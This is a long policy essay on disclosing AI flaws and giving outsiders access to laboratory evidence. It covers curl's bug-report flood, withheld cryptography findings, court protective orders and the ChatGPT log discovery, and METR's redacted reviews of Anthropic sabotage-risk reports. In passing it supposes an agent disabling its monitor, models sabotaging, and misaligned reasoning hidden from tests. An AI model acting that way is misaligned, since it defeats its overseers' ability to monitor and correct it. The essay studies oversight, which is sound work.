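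Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and of these only Anthropic's belonged to a laboratory. The systems were weakest at sharing reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A laboratory that warns a rival gives up an advantage, so laboratories are unlikely to share more without a rule or an intermediary.

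FLARE-AI is meant to be this intermediary. It is a form that is free to use, has six required fields, and can send one report to many developers, security agencies and incident databases. Experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape it, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving its reports. It does not store reports centrally, so it does not create a single place where a thief could steal them all.

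The designers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. It would also make it easier to waste laboratories' time, because one worthless submission could reach dozens of recipients. The designers acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse it.

### Reports written for the reward

Many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for confirmed flaws. The curl project offered them from April 2019 and had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time it stopped, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. That share fell below 5% in 2025, as people sent in long, convincing reports that AI models had made up.

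In a separate post from 2025, Stenberg estimates that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. If every report took that long, finding one real vulnerability would take 10 to 80 hours when 15% of reports were valid, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% were. In practice, the team could dismiss an obviously bad report in minutes. The burden came from polished reports, because somebody had to read the code to show that they were wrong.

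Bans and reputation scores did little, because a banned user could open a new account. Stenberg rejected the popular idea of charging people to submit reports. Handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the worthless reports had practically disappeared and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. The end of the bounty may not fully explain this recovery, because AI models had improved over the same months and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same change. The bounty does not fully explain the original surge either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, and the number of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly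 while curl's rose sharply.

The good reports then became a bigger problem than the bad ones. By April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. curl closed its reporting channel for all of July to give its maintainers a rest, as the Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) describes. For a time in October, curl received about ten reports a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026).

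Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled flaws of low or medium severity in public from the start. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that only a small private team can work on an embargoed report, while anyone can help with a public one. The team had quickly judged over 90% of recent submissions to be below high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. This seems reasonable for a volunteer project, but a laboratory with billions of dollars could hire more people before giving up its embargoes.

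In November, an Anthropic service that scans free software emailed the curl project 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers had asked for the scan. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not problems. The remaining report had the issue backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

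Nobody was acting in bad faith, and Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality, except that they tended to label everything a vulnerability. They still kept the maintainers busy for days. The limits on request volume described earlier would help a laboratory in curl's position, but an absolute cap could turn away a report of a serious flaw. It would be safer for the laboratory's own AI tools to rerun each reported attack and for a person to review the working ones first.

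### Companies that bury valid reports

Vendors can abuse an embargo by never ending it. Some bounty programmes pay only researchers who agree not to publish without the vendor's permission. A vendor can then pay a modest reward, decide that the flaw is not worth fixing and keep the researcher quiet indefinitely.

A company can also ask a court to block publication. In *Volkswagen v Garcia* (2013), Volkswagen persuaded the English High Court to block a paper on weaknesses in a chip that many car makers used to stop thieves starting a car. The researchers had warned the chip's manufacturer roughly nine months before they planned to publish. The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

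Volkswagen had a real concern, because owners could not fix the chip with a software update and publication might have helped thieves. But the eventual compromise suggests that the public could have read almost all of the paper two years earlier. So a laboratory that objects to publication should have to identify the passages that would help an attacker.

Independent AI researchers risk bans or legal action under some companies' terms of service. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow reasonable rules. The promise needs to include the right to publish after a fixed period. Otherwise a company can limit it to researchers who keep quiet, which protects the company more than the researcher.

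### Reporting flaws to governments

Some governments require companies to report flaws to them. China and the European Union have very different versions of this rule:

| | China, since September 2021 | European Union, since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Any security flaw it learns of in its network products | A flaw that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe security incident |
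| Deadline | Two days | An early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |
| Who receives it | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Limits on researchers | Generally no publication before a fix, and no sharing with foreigners other than the vendor | No general ban on publication |

China's rule has some sensible protections against abuse, such as a ban on exaggerating flaws or using them for extortion. It also requires flaws to be reported to the state within two days, while the rest of the world may not hear about them for months. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after one of the company's engineers reported a major flaw to the foreign group that maintained the software and the ministry was not promptly told (Reuters, 2021).

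*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, traces how reports to the ministry can reach China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* says the rule probably contributed to Chinese hackers' increased use of previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with this, but neither source proves that the state took a particular flaw from a company's report and used it in an attack.

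The EU's reporting duties come from its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold there. They would apply more clearly to a coding tool that people install than to a model that a laboratory runs on its own servers. In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal and governments could use for spying. They wanted companies to report flaws only after a fix was available, and wanted the law to forbid agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

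EU legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited what companies must report early. The 72-hour notice covers only the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and the full description can wait until 14 days after a fix is available. The receiving team can also delay sharing a report with other countries in exceptional cases. A thief would therefore learn less from the database than critics feared, though the name of a product under attack would still help them work out where to look.

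Democracies also keep software flaws secret for their own use. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years. Thieves stole its attack tool, and in April 2017 somebody published it. The following month, the WannaCry attack used the tool against more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

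An AI flaw with no complete fix would make this problem worse, because its entry would never leave the government's database. A regulator that only needs to know how serious a flaw is could collect the model's name, the likely harm and a contact at the laboratory, and leave the working attack with the laboratory. If the regulator needed to test the attack, its staff could do so there.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

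Anthropic and OpenAI recently had to decide how to disclose a flaw that no single company can fix. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

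They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, referring to these discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

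Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them endangered nobody. The difference between the two decisions follows the ordinary logic of coordinated disclosure, since the company withheld only details that attackers might use.

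The December case is harder because there is no vendor to write a patch. Thousands of organisations have to replace their cryptography, and they will not all do it within 90 days. They also need some warning, but attackers will learn from it roughly where to look. Urging everyone to adopt the new standards while withholding the methods seems a sensible compromise, because a skilled attacker learns that a weakness exists but still has to find it.

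Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for disclosing such discoveries carefully without slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she says nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg (2026), but their statement announced no pause.

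Her argument is persuasive about research, since a pause at two American companies would not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness. The companies benefit from that conclusion, but it does not depend on trusting them. The same argument limits how long secrecy can work. If other people are likely to find the weaknesses, the embargo only gives organisations time to switch, and somebody should check whether they are doing so.

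In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse. That conclusion requires trusting the companies and the government. Outsiders could better assess the unrelated results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published in November. A panel of cryptographers could read those papers, and it concluded that the new attack did not break the American standards.

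A similar panel could examine the December findings in confidence and publish only whether it agrees that there is no immediate threat. It should also see the dates of the discoveries, because without them nobody else can check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly. The government could announce a date, perhaps in mid-2027, for deciding what else to release.

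## Giving documents to restricted readers, as courts do

A confidential panel can read dangerous findings partly because nobody on it is the company's opponent. American courts have a harder task, because a judge can order a company to give its secrets to people working for its opponent in a lawsuit, sometimes a direct competitor. The judge can punish those people if they misuse what they read. Elon Musk runs a rival laboratory, xAI, but when he sued OpenAI, his lawyers could still demand its internal records.

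Freedom-of-information law does not allow this kind of restricted release, but courts do. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that let a newspaper see a religious group's donor records but not publish them. The group's leader had sued the newspaper for defamation. The newspaper could still print the same facts if it learned them some other way.

### What an opponent may see

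Under the federal rules, each side can demand information relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by considering how much is at stake, which side holds the information, what each side can afford, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. If a customer sues a laboratory because its coding agent deleted the customer's files, the agent's logs from that day are clearly relevant. A demand for every transcript the laboratory holds would probably fail, unless the case depended on how often such deletions happen.

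A company that has to hand over secrets can ask for a protective order. These orders usually sort documents into tiers:

| Label | Who may usually read it | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | The lawyers, their experts, and some of the opponent's staff | Use only for the lawsuit |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Outside lawyers, approved experts and sometimes a few named in-house lawyers | The opponent's managers and engineers never see it |
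| Source code | The same lawyers and experts | Reading on a locked-down computer with no internet connection, and only limited printouts |

Each side normally has to name its experts in advance, so that the other can object to one who also works for a competitor.

The company chooses the confidentiality label, and lawyers tend to choose a restrictive one. But the opponent has read the document and can challenge the label before a judge, who makes the company justify it. Readers of a safety framework published under California's SB 53 are worse off, because they have to guess what a redaction hides before they can dispute it.

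When the two sides disagree about whether one should see the other's document at all, the judge can read it privately. If there are too many documents, or they are too technical, the judge can appoint a special master, an outside expert who manages the dispute and recommends rulings. A party that mistakenly hands over a document protected by legal privilege can demand it back, and the recipient must return it, destroy it or set it aside until the judge decides.

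### Readers who cannot forget

Returning a document does not remove it from the reader's memory. A lawyer who sincerely promises never to repeat a rival's pricing plan may still remember it when a client asks what to charge.

In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a trade case, a lower court had kept competitors' confidential data from a company's in-house lawyers simply because they were in-house. The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning and told judges to look at what each lawyer does. Under this test, judges exclude lawyers involved in "competitive decisionmaking", meaning that they advise on decisions, such as pricing or product design, that the client makes in light of similar information about a competitor. A judge might therefore give the data to an in-house lawyer who only handles lawsuits but withhold it from an outside lawyer who helps plan the client's products.

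While a patent application is pending, the applicant's lawyer can rewrite its claims, which define what the patent covers. A lawyer who has read a rival's unreleased product plans could word the claims to cover that product, perhaps without meaning to. *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) set out when a court may bar such a lawyer from patent work for a time. The party seeking the bar must show that it reasonably matches the risk in what information triggers it, what activities it forbids, how long it lasts and what subject matter it covers. Information about unreleased technology may justify a bar, but financial records normally won't.

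A lawyer can still get an exemption. They must show that their patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions on the same subject, and that losing this lawyer would hurt the client more than accidental use of the secrets would hurt the rival.

Barring people who read confidential documents from related work for competitors is the best tool courts have against a rival who only wants the answer, because it doesn't depend on catching anyone in a lie. It would also work well for AI if the bar is kept narrow. Someone who reads only incident counts needs no bar, while someone who studies the design of a monitoring classifier could agree not to build monitors for a competitor for a year. A ban on working for any AI company would exclude many of the people best able to judge the evidence, since safety researchers often move between laboratories.

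An AI model could avoid the memory problem altogether, because a neutral body could run it on the documents in a sealed environment, keep the approved answers and delete the rest. The laboratory and the public would both have to trust whoever chose the model and checked its answers.

### Sizing the ChatGPT sample

The largest test of these methods on an AI laboratory began when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other publishers joined later. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles to its users, and the evidence is in private conversations between ChatGPT and people who are not involved in the lawsuit.

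In May 2024 the publishers asked for logs related to their content. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses old conversations, so it could not find every mention of The New York Times without decompressing billions of them. The two sides turned to sampling. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million before agreeing to 20 million.

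The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant. For a random sample, that implies:

| Sample size | Relevant conversations expected | Margin of error on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 6% to 14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 2% to 6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | 0.7% to 1.7% |

At 95% confidence, the margin of error as a fraction of the rate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of relevant conversations. Twenty million logs should therefore be enough to show whether copying is rare, but they might contain only a few examples of copying from a small newspaper.

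Anyone checking a random sample of a laboratory's safety records is also likely to miss rare events. If an agent disables its monitor once in every 100,000 runs, someone who reads 10,000 random transcripts has about a 90% chance of finding no cases.

### The order to hand over every log

OpenAI spent more than two months removing identifying details from the sample. It then offered to search the logs for the publishers' work and produce only the matches, but the publishers wanted all 20 million logs.

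OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant, and that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. It later called the order one of the largest transfers of private personal information a federal district court had ever required (*Memorandum of Law*, 2025). The concern is real, because deleting a name may not hide someone who describes an unusual job in a small town.

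Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered production of the whole sample on 7 November 2025. In her *Order*, she wrote that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order were inadequate. She also cited music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the court had ordered production of a full sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered those records, so the court in that case never had to weigh the privacy of users who objected.

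ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to turn over the logs in January 2026. According to the Ars Technica article *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he agreed that even conversations without copied text might bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. The logs did not become public, because the protective order still applied to them.

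If OpenAI had searched the logs itself, its choice of search terms would have determined what counted as evidence. A safety reviewer would have the same problem if a laboratory offered only the transcripts its own software had flagged, because the software may have missed the most worrying incidents.

Discovery also affected people whose conversations were never in the sample. In May 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. This duty ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

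### What OpenAI could search

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". A new version arrived in late January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say their names and web addresses were still blacked out in places, which made it harder to search for their articles.

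In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as recently discovered and reports that the two sides would discuss privacy protections in a confidential conference.

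The publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of misleading the court for two years (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco swore in May 2025 that the company had no mechanism to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say he admitted under questioning in April 2026 that it could search its logs. OpenAI had also assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, before the lawsuit began.

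They add that the agreed sample was no longer the one they had chosen. OpenAI replaced over a million logs because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. If the logs dropped out at random, replacing them would hardly change the measured rate of copying. The publishers' expert argues that the replacements left out too many conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online, which could make copying seem rarer than it was.

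These are one side's accusations. OpenAI had earlier told the court that its internal tests addressed a different question from the publishers', and that the 78 million conversations were incomplete and unrepresentative. It also said in May 2026 that the computer the publishers used for inspections had held this dataset for over a year. If so, the publishers had access to the evidence they wanted without knowing it. This is a risk in any inspection where the company supplies the data with little explanation.

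The public version of the motion blacks out most of Monaco's important answers, so outsiders can read the accusation but little of the testimony behind it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by 2 November the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

The time it took to test OpenAI's claim about burden matters for safety disclosure. OpenAI said that searching would be slow and expensive. To challenge that, the publishers needed access to internal documents, a sworn witness, and a judge willing to order that witness to return because he had been badly prepared the first time. By their count, the wider dispute took at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. A researcher has none of these means of checking when a laboratory says a question would take too long to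 answer.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Laboratories can make excessive demands too. OpenAI asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool used inside The New York Times, and Judge Wang refused the request in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025). Many of the groups that scrutinise laboratories, unlike a newspaper, can't afford to fight such a demand.

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits, according to Particle News' *OpenAI’s subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. A subpoena can compel someone outside a lawsuit to produce evidence, and a lawyer can issue one without asking a judge first. Six of the groups had no part in the case, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information about donors and all communications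 mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. One critic, Encode, had sided with Musk in court. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports that Kwon said using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. OpenAI denied opposing California's SB 53, which Encode had supported.

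The groups saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them. Tyler Johnston, who founded a small watchdog called The Midas Project, said it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would gladly have told OpenAI so if asked. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he also said insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of news about the subpoena. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a Verge article, the law professor James Grimmelmann pointed out that both complying and fighting would be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. The article adds that the court seemed sceptical of OpenAI's demands. None of the coverage from that autumn reports a ruling that the subpoenas to the non-profits were improper.

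OpenAI's question about funding was reasonable, because the target of a campaign and the public both have an interest in knowing whether a competitor secretly paid for it. But searching every message that mentions three names could occupy a small charity for weeks, while a signed statement about funding takes a few minutes. OpenAI could have asked for the statement first and demanded records only from groups whose answers it had grounds to doubt.

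A safety channel that asks requesters who funds them could create a similar risk. If an intermediary stores the names of anonymous critics, a laboratory could later try to subpoena those names. The intermediary can reduce this risk by deleting identities after checking them, unless it has a legal duty to keep them.

### Restricted reading without a judge

A laboratory could adopt much of this court practice by contract. It could let approved people read its records in a secure room, forbid copies, and apply a narrow version of the competitive bar. Readers would see much more than they would in a redacted document, and a rival seeking the records would have to find someone willing to sign the contract.

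Enforcement would be weaker than in court. A judge can hold someone who breaks a protective order in contempt, with fines and sometimes jail. A laboratory with only a contract would have to sue, prove the breach and probably show what it had lost. As with penalties for bad-faith requests, the threat of a lawsuit would weigh more heavily on a graduate student than on a rival's consultant.

Nobody could punish the laboratory either. Because it volunteers its records, it could black out a thousand passages in each one and do nothing more. It could also claim that a search was impossible without having an engineer confirm this under oath. Restricted reading can work as oversight only if the laboratory agrees beforehand to let someone independent reject its redactions and question its staff, and to accept the result.

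A standing channel also lacks two useful features of a lawsuit. A lawsuit has an opponent with money at stake, who will read thousands of documents because any one of them might win the case. A lawsuit also ends, and protective orders generally require the lawyers to return or destroy the documents when it does. A permanent channel would keep adding people who know the laboratory's secrets. Each review should therefore have its own closing date, after which the reader loses access but keeps the right to discuss the agreed findings.

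### When secrecy orders hide a danger

Critics argue that protective orders have kept the public from learning about dangerous products. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of federal product-defect lawsuits from the previous two decades. In about half, judges had let the parties seal evidence relevant to public health or safety, usually without explaining why. In a state case, evidence about how Purdue Pharma marketed the opioid OxyContin stayed sealed after the company settled with West Virginia in 2004.

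This can happen without anyone planning a cover-up. The two sides agree on a broad protective order at the start because it lets them exchange documents sooner. The injured person's lawyer wants compensation, the company wants silence, and a busy judge has little reason to disturb a settlement that satisfies both. Documents the parties exchanged but never filed in court then stay private.

Documents used in court are more likely to become public. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that records unsealed in the Times case in September 2026 showed that OpenAI's head of ChatGPT had described AI products as an "existential threat" to publishers. That remark became public because somebody had used it in a legal argument. An equally revealing email about a failed safety test would probably have stayed hidden, since it had nothing to do with copyright.

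Some states have tried to prevent this. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard, and lets journalists and others affected challenge them. But it defines a hazard as something that has already caused injury and is likely to cause more, so a monitoring system that misses most test attacks would not qualify until someone got hurt. Texas's rule suits AI better because it covers information with a probable adverse effect on public health or safety, and applies to some documents that nobody has filed in court.

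A bill introduced repeatedly in Congress since the 1990s would make federal judges consider public safety before they approve a protective order. Opponents, including the federal judiciary's policy body, have objected that judges would have to do this before knowing what the documents contain. Another objection is that companies might fight over each document if they could not rely on confidentiality. Both objections are strongest at the start of a case. A judge could avoid them by approving the order quickly and reviewing it when a reader identifies a specific danger.

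Car safety has a simpler remedy. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, recommended that protective orders and settlements always let the parties report safety information to the agency. A lawyer who finds evidence of a dangerous brake can then warn the regulator without publishing the brake's design.

Every agreement for reading a laboratory's records should include the same exception to confidentiality, allowing readers to report safety problems to California's Office of Emergency Services or the European Commission. For example, a reader who learned that a monitor missed nine out of ten test attacks could report this without revealing which attacks worked. Readers should also be free to say publicly that they made a report, because the California office does not have to read what members of the public send it.

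## Outside reviewers who see the evidence and publish conclusions

Outside reviewers read a laboratory's records so that they can publish their conclusions, whereas someone who reads similar records under a protective order usually can't tell the public what was in them. In the arrangement METR now prefers, the laboratory may remove particular facts from the published account, but the reviewer controls the conclusions.

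Suppose a reviewer learns that a laboratory's monitor missed 41 of 100 test attacks, nearly all of them hidden in long coding tasks. The laboratory could insist on removing the number and the kind of task, but it could not stop the reviewer from writing that the monitor misses too many attacks. A rival would learn almost nothing it could copy, and an attacker would learn that the monitor is weak but not where. The laboratory would also have dealt with one careful reviewer instead of hundreds of strangers, though everyone else would have to trust that reviewer.

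### How METR's terms developed

METR started with much weaker terms. It ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asks people not to call these tests audits, because they provided no meaningful oversight.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, and unredacted sample data from its tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on and interviewed key employees. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether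 any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered four things:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the reasons Anthropic gave in public were true
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any redacted fact mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

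The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. METR also confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that Anthropic had not removed anything else.

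METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but it did publish the questions, so anyone can now ask them of another laboratory.

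Later reviews found a gap in this method. In March 2026, METR (2026) checked five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected Anthropic's labels for some of them. Two months later, it reviewed an Anthropic report on AI models that do AI research, which had no marked redactions. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence. A company can therefore withhold most of its evidence without redacting anything, and a reviewer who checks only redactions will miss the omission.

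METR (2026) originally found that that report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. METR published its original review alongside the updated one and explained the differences, so readers can see that the criticism came before the changes.

METR's four-company assessment, published in May 2026, gave the companies a more limited role. They let METR read their internal models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

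METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a redaction summary, a short statement of whether hidden evidence affected the conclusions. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. A reader could therefore treat the public argument as nearly complete. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the depth of access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

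METR's October 2026 statement of its approach includes the right to publish such a summary. This discourages selective redaction because if a company deletes an embarrassing number, METR can tell readers that the number was important.

METR still accepts weaker terms for some work. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) also wrote a summary of its Claude Mythos 5.2 test that Anthropic could edit, and METR then approved the final text.

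| METR's work | What METR had | What the company could do to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Internal models with raw reasoning, and answers to questions | Withhold non-public evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards | Approve or reject the whole post |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |
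| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The model, through an ordinary software connection, and some information from Anthropic | Edit the summary, subject to METR's agreement |

All four posts appeared under METR's name within six months. Someone who reads only the headline can't tell which ones the company could rewrite, so it is useful that METR explains the terms at the top of each post.

### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

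The hardest test of this arrangement so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

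*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. The list included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it was more open than METR expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models for this project, although it had tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 under the separate agreement.

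Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a gradable result, such as making a program run faster. The team said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally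 well.

Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes add up, AI contributes 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for a training run.

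METR could share its most general conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence for them. The public therefore got the benchmark analysis, which supports anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, without much of the evidence that persuaded most of the team to settle on roughly a doubling. Mowshowitz writes that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

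Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions, the risk of speeding up other developers, without endorsing it. METR also said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and notes elsewhere in the text describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Even a vague entry helps, because a regulator can use it to work out what to ask for. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. An unredacted copy would therefore not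 settle the question, but it would let other experts base any disagreement with METR on the evidence.

A committee of the British House of Commons has already asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to supply either the report or the missing information. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

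His second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. Publishing a training secret would give it to every rival, but showing it to a few legislators would do so only if one of them leaked it. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a parliamentary committee could protect the report, but it could let the committee's technical adviser read it at Anthropic's office. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

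### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

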